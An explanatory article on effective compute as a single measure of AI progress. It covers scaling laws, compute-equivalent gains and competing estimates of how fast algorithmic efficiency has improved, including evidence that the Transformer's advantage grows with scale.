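# Effective compute as a single measure of AI progress

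## What is effective compute, and what is it used for?

Effective compute measures progress in artificial intelligence by the amount of computation an older training method would have needed to match a newer model. Better chips, bigger budgets, better training methods and refinements after training all raise it, so it combines several kinds of progress into one number. Forecasters extrapolate it to estimate when AI systems will reach a given ability. AI companies have used it to decide when a new model differs enough from the last one to be tested again for dangers.

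### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, that its training took. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model trains on. This amounts to six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

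That formula describes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this stage as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

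Loss is the usual measure of how well pretraining has gone. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, builds it up from single predictions. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The model's surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives one bit of surprise, and one eighth gives three. The pretraining loss is the average surprise over the whole text, which is two bits for a text of just these two tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2² = 4, which means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both. Comparing models requires scoring them on the same text, preferably text that none of them trained on. For instance, *Interpreting a recent acceleration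 in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI scored 13 of its models on one fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase.

Loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow, and a fitted curve that describes the fall is a scaling law. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no amount of scale would remove. The other two terms are the errors that come from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D increase. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from real training runs. The curve flattens as compute increases, and each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount. This is why the field plots compute on a logarithmic scale and describes increases as factors. Effective compute depends on using the scaling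 law in reverse, to calculate how much compute a method would need to reach a given loss, even if nobody has done a training run that large.

### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most people care more about what a model can do than about its prediction loss, and they usually test this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are hard to compare with one another. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%. Both gains are five percentage points, but the first cuts errors about 500-fold, while the second cuts them by less than half.

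The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) attempts to put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, computes it from 41 benchmarks using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI fits a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, all together, from benchmark scores alone, with no information about compute or release date. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 160 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.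 According to the third-party summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks to the public ones.

### Turning a gain into compute

The compute-equivalent gain takes a different route to a common scale. It converts an improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps. Train a model without the improvement, as efficiently as possible, using compute C, and measure its performance. Train a model with the improvement, using the same C, and measure again. Estimate the compute C′ that would have reached the second, higher result without the improvement. Then divide:

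compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The older way of training is the reference method, and a gain has no meaning until someone names it. Effective compute follows by multiplication:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

A new model's effective compute is the amount of compute at which the reference method's curve reaches the same result. For the improved model in Davidson and colleagues' procedure, this amount is C′.

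Epoch AI illustrates compute-equivalent gain with a graph. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows capability. The reference method is a rising line, and a better method is a parallel line to its left. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute-equivalent gain. The better method can reach the same capability with less compute, or greater capability with the same compute. Because the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every level of capability.

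Suppose last year's method used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, and a new method would reach the same result with a third of that. The compute-equivalent gain is 3. The developer has also quadrupled its compute budget, and it uses all 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method. Effective compute is then 3 × 4 × 10²⁴, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times the figure for last year's model. The chips performed only four times as many operations. The remaining factor of three is an estimate of how much more compute the old method would have needed to match the new model, usually in a training run that nobody will carry out.

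The fourfold budget can come apart in the same way. Perhaps the developer spent twice as much money on chips that deliver twice as many operations per dollar. Perhaps it also has a new post-training technique that is worth another factor of five. The whole calculation is then

growth in effective compute = spending × hardware × pretraining methods × post-training

or 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and this gives a way to divide the credit. In the simpler twelvefold case, the extra compute accounts for 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale and the better method for 44%.

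### From image recognition to forecasts and safety policies

Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, set out the idea in 2020. They started with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that began the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later designs, mostly from public code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and counted the operations. The target was 79.1%, with an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The required compute, passes multiplied by operations per image, had therefore fallen 44-fold in seven years. Hardware improving at the original Moore's-law rate would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

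The 44-fold figure is less precise than it looks. AlexNet's accuracy had nearly leveled off well before training ended, and Hernandez and Brown point out that it had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, only 0.3 percentage points below its final level. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, about a third smaller.

An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency up to 2018, before EfficientNet appeared, to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They also split the 300,000-fold growth into better hardware and a remainder for larger budgets and more chips working in parallel. At one doubling every two years, hardware accounts for roughly 8-fold growth over six years, which leaves a remainder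 of nearly 40,000-fold. On those figures, larger budgets and parallel computing contributed most to the rise in effective compute, and algorithms contributed somewhat more than hardware.

Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative. They defined the product by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up until they matched those of 2018, with more compute, the larger models and datasets that go with it and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first thought of asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a vast supply of compute, but nobody can observe that. They also suspected that their factor of 25 was too low, because it leaves out the progress that makes an ability possible at all. Scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken a thousand times as much compute or more.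 For some comparisons of this sort the factor is astronomical, and in those cases Hernandez and Brown doubted that the number means much and recommended looking at the whole scaling curve instead.

Later researchers replaced the direct count with statistics. Ho and colleagues credit Erdil and Besiroglu, who in 2022 fitted a scaling law to image models of different dates, and they carried the approach over to language models. Their version gives a model an "effective" number of parameters and an "effective" quantity of data, both of which grow with the calendar year even when the actual numbers stay put. If new methods make each parameter do the work of two and each token the work of one and a half, then 6ND comes out three times as large, and effective compute has tripled at no extra cost. (Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months.)

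Davidson and colleagues extended this accounting to improvements made after pretraining. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those benchmarks at more than 20. The fine-tuning used around 0.1% as much compute as pretraining. The method typically gives lower bounds like this one, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and published results in which a small enhanced model outscores a larger plain one don't show how much larger the plain model would have to be to match it.

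Forecasters use effective compute to estimate when AI will gain a given ability. A forecaster who estimates how much compute the ability would need with today's methods must also estimate how fast that requirement is falling, which can change the predicted date substantially. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for very advanced AI. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been over a decade too late because the model allowed for too little progress in software. Effective compute is also central to the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Nearly all the growth would then have to come from the compute-equivalent gain. Companies also use the measure for practical decisions. For example,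 Anthropic's safety policy once made a fourfold rise in effective compute a trigger for new testing.

### Why a single number appeals

Effective compute is attractive partly because of its unit. FLOP correspond to chips running for a certain time at a certain price, whereas an ECI score of 150 is a position on a scale that Epoch AI chose for convenience. Davidson and colleagues aptly call the compute-equivalent gain a "common currency". Ten points on a mathematics benchmark are hard to compare with a 10% fall in perplexity, but if one improvement is worth a threefold larger training run and the other a fivefold larger one, a research manager at least knows what each would have cost to achieve through scale alone.

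Effective compute is also well suited to extrapolation. Spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency have each tended to grow by a roughly steady percentage, so each follows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute is their product, so it does too. A benchmark score can't be extrapolated this way for long because it can't exceed 100%.

For policy, the most useful property of effective compute may be that it can be separated into the computing power that money buys and the gains from better algorithms. Cost figures alone combine the two. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest in which the price of training an image classifier to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 design, fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Over four years, the operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold. The drop in price also reflected cheaper cloud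 computing, newer chips and fuller use of each chip, along with any better algorithms. The distinction matters because governments can count chips and restrict their sale, whereas a training method can spread through a paper or a departing employee. Epoch AI notes that once a method has spread, other developers can catch up soon after one laboratory's breakthrough, and people with far less money can develop abilities that first took a frontier budget.

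### The assumptions behind a single number

Effective compute works as a single measure if one factor, G, fully describes an improvement. If the reference method reaches performance f(C) with compute C, the new method must reach f(G × C) with the same compute. G must be the same for every compute budget, performance measure and task. When several improvements are combined, the overall G must be the product of their separate values.

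The parallel lines in Epoch AI's picture represent an improvement whose gain is the same at every compute budget, but Epoch AI warns that the real lines may not be parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, and a threefold gain in a small experiment would be a poor guide to the gain in a frontier training run.

The performance measure used to compare models must also be neutral. Matching two models by pretraining loss can give a different effective-compute factor than matching them by task scores. The difference is clearest for reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. A comparison based on loss therefore shows no gain from reinforcement learning, while one based on mathematics problems may show a large gain.

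Even if progress is measured only by task scores, effective compute works as a single measure only if an enhancement gives the same gain on every task. Davidson and colleagues say their own estimates do not imply this. An enhancement that raises one benchmark score as much as five times the training compute would is not necessarily as useful overall, because extra pretraining tends to help with nearly every task, while a tool such as a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

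The assumption that efficiency gains multiply, both with each other and with training compute, gets the least attention, perhaps because it is so convenient. Hernandez and Brown warned that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict, and there are signs of this in their own figures. Batch normalization, which steadies training, had cut the compute needed for one level of image accuracy 14-fold. GoogLeNet, a 2014 design whose developers credited a different idea, was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. Multiplying the two gives 60, more than the 44-fold total for every improvement up to 2019. The accuracy targets differed, so this doesn't prove that the gains overlap. A technique's factor can also change with the training compute it is supposed to multiply. For example, asking a language model to reason step by step typically helps large models more than small ones.

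## How fast has algorithmic efficiency improved, and how is that measured?

Researchers estimate that the training compute needed to reach a fixed result falls by a factor of between about 1.6 and about 60 each year. They call this fall algorithmic progress, although the usual measurements include gains from better data. Because the gains compound, the lowest estimate implies about a 10-fold reduction over five years, and the highest implies a reduction of nearly 800 million-fold.

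Almost all the estimates are observational. Researchers infer the rate of improvement from the release dates, compute and performance of existing models. One method tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a fixed score. The other fits a statistical relationship between compute, release date and performance across many models.

### Following the record for least compute

Aaron Scher used the first method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Scher measured performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took most training-compute figures from Epoch AI's database.

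Scher listed every model that reached a given score, such as 30, in order of release date, and kept only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The slope of a straight line through the remaining models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the rate of improvement. At a score of 30, the line falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, so the compute needed to reach that score shrank about 17-fold annually.

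Scher repeated this at every fifth point from 5 to 65. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data came to 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. The individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the highest figure shows how a few models can distort the method. The line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that used a great deal of compute. About a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, by Epoch AI's estimate. As Scher acknowledges, nobody discovered an order of magnitude of better algorithms in that week. (Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate above 3,000-fold at that level, so it isn't the only culprit.)

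Errors in the compute figures also bias the result. The method keeps only the models that used the least compute, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year, largely because of a few such errors. After considering other evidence, Scher made a best guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

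The measured rate of progress can depend as much on the target score as on the choice of models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how long it takes for the compute needed for image classification to halve at different accuracy levels. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, close to what AlexNet achieved in 2012, and 0.67 months for 88%, close to the best models at the time of the study. For the same task, these are improvements of about 3-fold and 250,000-fold a year.

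Scher describes the record as measuring catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match an ability after somebody has first reached it. Unlike the pioneer, followers know that the goal is achievable and can use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods would bring to the best models if compute stayed the same. Hernandez and Brown's definition of effective compute needs the frontier rate, since it is based on how much compute the old methods would have required to reach an ability first. Catch-up progress is easier to observe, but it could be much faster than frontier progress.

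### Fitting one equation to many models

The historical baseline for language models comes from the second method. Ho and colleagues took the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and replaced the parameter count, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the publication year, Y:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted:

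L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Here β describes how strongly loss responds to more data, and β_year describes how much the data term falls each year when the amount of data stays the same. Their ratio, β′ = β_year/β, is the amount of extra data that has the same effect as a year of progress. The ratio α_year/α gives the corresponding rate for parameters.

The time in which effective data doubles is T_D = ln 2/β′, and for effective parameters it is T_N = ln 2/α′. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates add, and the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, follows from

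1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and found the information they needed for 231 of them. These models dated from 2012 to 2023 and had perplexity scores on WikiText or Penn Treebank, standard collections of encyclopedia and newspaper text. They compared about 90 versions of their equation for loss by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). Governments see a similar range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which gives 2- to 6-fold per year and attributes it to a 2024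 study.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Over the same years, the compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Better methods account for a little over a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, or nearly two years of progress.

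The 22,000-fold total is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Early researchers rarely spent enough compute on the old methods to allow such a comparison. The equation also leaves out gains that change with scale, which could make a long extrapolation misleading. Epoch AI reports that a calculation on updated data widened the interval for the yearly rate to between 1.5- and 64-fold, with the central estimate unchanged.

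### What if some laboratories have better methods?

The equation assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, which falsely implies that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given day. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains that differences in the quality of methods could distort the estimate, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

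If the laboratories with the best methods also have the largest datasets, their models will have unusually low loss, partly because of the methods. The fit accounts for dataset size but not for differences in methods between laboratories, so it attributes too much of the improvement to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and since β is the denominator in β_year/β, the estimated rate of progress is too low. The opposite bias is also possible. A laboratory with excellent methods might stay ahead without a huge dataset, while a weaker rival compensates by using more data. The fit then underestimates the effect of data, so β is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

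Whitfill tested this on artificial data, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. The true rate in the simulation was 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% a year when quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Ho and colleagues' results hint that the second kind of bias is present. Experiments that vary the amount of data but not the method put β at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, their estimated exponential growth rate is about nine times too high. Correcting it would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce a 2.7-fold yearly gain to about 12%.

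Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and it is too rough to use as a correction because it comes from a simplified version of the equation that contains only data, and the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Still, the objection is serious because a larger dataset of the same kind wouldn't answer it. Whitfill recommends running experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random, or using natural variation that affects only one of them.

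### Estimates from benchmark scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids this problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. It uses the capability scores that underlie the Epoch Capabilities Index, on an earlier scale where GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation is

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and b represents the quality of its algorithms and data. The slope, k, is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in compute.

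To find k, the researchers used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes. Models in one generation share a training recipe, so differences in capability should mainly reflect differences in compute. The average slope, k, was 0.168. They then calculated b for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a year of better software improved capability about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute.

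That figure depends heavily on twelve models, because the slope is in an exponent and a modest change in it has a large effect. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives a slope of 0.20 and a rate of about 4-fold a year. Using only LLaMA 3.1 gives a slope of 0.12 and a rate of about 20-fold, because a lower slope attributes less of the progress to compute and more to software. Across the three families and their confidence intervals, the rate ranges from 1- to 50-fold a year.

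Other analyses of the same scores don't narrow the range. Fitting k to all models together gives 2.7- to 3.5-fold a year, but this probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A regression on compute and date gives 20-fold. The researchers also applied the record-following method to narrow bands of capability and found a median of 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 400 across bands, but they considered this result unreliable and put it in an appendix. Scher counters that this approach uses more models than the main analysis, and also objects that the main analysis excludes distilled models, even though developers can and do learn from existing systems. The objection to excluding them is reasonable if the goal is to estimate how soon others will catch up, but the exclusion makes more sense for measuring frontier progress.

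### What each estimate holds fixed

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a low-end estimate based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. The main contest limits models to about 124 million active parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, and everyone uses the same training data and eight identical chips. Competitors can change the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and other details of training. Gundlach found that record times fell mainly because these changes reduced the number of operations. More efficient use of the chips accounted for only about a 1.1-fold speedup in total.

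Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year depends on the choice of dates. The contest began in 2024 from a GPT-2-style starting point, but Gundlach spreads the total gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026. Over the two years of the contest alone, the same gain would be more than 5-fold a year. The longer period seems better, since many of the winning ideas had been around for some time, but the contest also rewards tricks that work only for this one small model.

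Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that his personal guess was that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His figure counts all training compute, including post-training. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimated 6.3-fold a year, although most of the measured rates he gathered, at fixed perplexity or fixed scores on two question-answering benchmarks, were between 2.5 and 3.5.

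| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Loss, training data and approximate model size |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3) | Loss on standard texts; pretraining only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold (1 to 50 across model families) | Capability score from many benchmarks; excludes distilled models |
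| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, record-following | Median 10-fold (2 to 400 across capability bands) | A narrow band of the same capability score |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | Capability in general; counts all training compute |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | Score on an average of ten benchmarks; includes distilled models |

Estimated rates are higher when the method holds fewer factors fixed. Gundlach estimates that allowing for better data would raise the speedrun's rate from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold, close to Ho and colleagues' result. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, and Scher's method allows newer models to learn from older ones. Some of the increase could also be a real acceleration, because Scher's data begin in 2023, the year Ho and colleagues' data end.

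### Checking the rates against pairs of models

Comparing two individual models provides a rough check that requires much less statistics. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The relation between compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models can be used to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match that score. The estimate is between 30 and 3,000 times as much, which over five years is an efficiency gain of about 2- to 5-fold a year.

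According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but activates only 3.6 billion for each token, whereas GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion. The 6ND approximation implies that gpt-oss-20b could train on nearly fifty times as many tokens as GPT-3 with the same compute.

A second pair suggests faster progress. The Chinese developer Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Scher calculated that the newer model used about a tenth as much training compute, and it performed better. At that pace, the compute requirement would fall about 40-fold in a year. However, Scher deliberately chose two models near the efficiency record, and a gap of a few months makes any yearly rate sensitive to the exact dates.

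The two pairs don't establish the rate, but they make very slow progress hard to believe, at least on benchmarks. If methods had improved by only 12% a year, as the extreme version of Whitfill's correction implies, efficiency would have less than doubled between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Whitfill's objection could still hold, because it concerns loss on a fixed text, and much of the gain on MMLU could come from data and post-training that do little for prediction loss.

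### Poor data and different questions

Estimates would probably disagree less if laboratories published accurate figures for training compute. Companies often keep these figures secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have to estimate trends from a handful of models. This lack of data seems to explain the difference between 4-fold from LLaMA 2 and 20-fold from LLaMA 3.1, since both figures are meant to measure the same thing. It also seems to explain the 30,000-fold result at one of Scher's score levels.

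Gundlach's 1.6-fold and Scher's 16-fold estimates would differ even with perfect records, and could both be right, because they measure different things. Gundlach measures how much better programmers have become at training one small model on fixed data, while Scher measures how much less compute a newcomer needs to reach a benchmark score by any available means, including learning from the models that reached it first.

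Similar estimates of algorithmic progress don't necessarily confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses three well-known figures that appear to agree: Ho and colleagues' halving time of about 8 months; a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and a rate of about 3-fold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues. The last figure is for the cost of inference, or running a finished model, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. A small model that learns from a large one can be very cheap to run even if the large one was expensive to train, so inference costs can fall quickly without a similar fall in the cost of reaching the frontier.

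Amodei's figure may also include improvements that belong elsewhere in the calculation. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and can use only 40% because they are difficult to connect. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%, which they could call a 1.5-fold gain from better software. But anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% use, and then multiplies by 1.5, has counted the same improvement twice.

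Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates how fast inference efficiency improves by pooling four growth rates. They cover the price of running language models, the compute for pretraining them, the part of pretraining progress that doesn't depend on scale, and image classification. The rates range from about 9% to more than 3-fold a year, and the pooled rate is about 2.5-fold. Tadepalli acknowledges that the three training figures do not measure inference efficiency, and finds that the efficiency rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the paper's model. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the four studies measured, which pooling cannot remove, though it can reduce random error.

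## Is an algorithm's gain the same at every scale of compute?

Many refinements to language models seem to save about the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. But the most important change, the switch to the Transformer, appears to save a far larger proportion in large runs, so any single figure for its gain is right at only one scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence. It replaces the usual multiplier with a function f(C), the gain at compute C. If the old method uses compute C to reach a result, the new method needs only C/f(C). For example, if f is 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 30 at 10²⁴, the new method can match the smaller run with a third of the compute and the larger run with a thirtieth. An ordinary compute-equivalent gain is the value of f at one chosen C.

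Two scaling laws show when f is constant. Suppose both methods have the same irreducible loss, and that their remaining loss is A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one. The exponents a and b determine how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The two methods match when

A × C^(−a) = B × (C/f(C))^(−b)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks as compute grows, and beyond some scale the new method is worse than the old one.

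The best algorithm can depend on scale. An ordinary computer algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem can be slower than one whose time grows with the square, if the problem is small and the first has a large fixed overhead, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* points out. The paper also cites an experiment in which a miniature Transformer for images performed badly when it had only as much compute as a network from 1989. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs and found that the best one could change with scale.

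### Small gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component of a model to see how much it contributes. Their base model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and they measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

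| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each block instead of after it | Stability of training | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | How training adjusts each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function inside each layer | 1.17 |
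| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | The normalization formula | 1.09 |
| Choice among three learning-rate schedules | How step size changes during training | Under 1.05 |

Together, these changes improved efficiency by less than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to imitate an early Transformer, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, while multiplying the separate results would give a 3.55-fold loss. They also compared their modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading type of language model before 2017. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

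Gundlach and colleagues suggest the analogy of putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed to progress. The size of the discrepancy depends on the method of comparison. Comparing individual training curves rather than fitted scaling laws gives a 2.7-fold gain for the modern Transformer over the early one and a 5.9-fold gain over the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains still predicts too much in both cases.

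Most of the 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained at this scale, even after adding generous estimates for advances that weren't tested. Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies for three of these: better data (3-fold), better ways of dividing text into tokens (about 1.6-fold), and mixture-of-experts models (2-fold). A mixture-of-experts model contains many small "expert" networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Multiplying these estimates by the 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

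### The Transformer's growing advantage

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before. In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on earlier ones, and training can process the whole passage in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained both on web text, with Transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted power laws to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

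The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Putting these into the equation for f(C) makes the gain proportional to about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues' single estimate of the Transformer's gain, about 7-fold, is close to the result for the smallest models.

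The later refinements, by contrast, made little difference to the slope. The exponent was 0.089 for the imitation early Transformer and 0.093 for the modern version, and changing the optimizer also had little effect. Gundlach and colleagues treat these gains as independent of scale, which is reasonable over the range they tested. But even this small gap in exponents, if real, would raise the gain about 1.6-fold over five orders of magnitude of compute.

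### A mistake that became more expensive

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. A 2020 scaling study led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under that rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so the same developer would increase each roughly tenfold. Later studies attributed the error to several causes, including the small size of the models and a failure to count some of their parameters.

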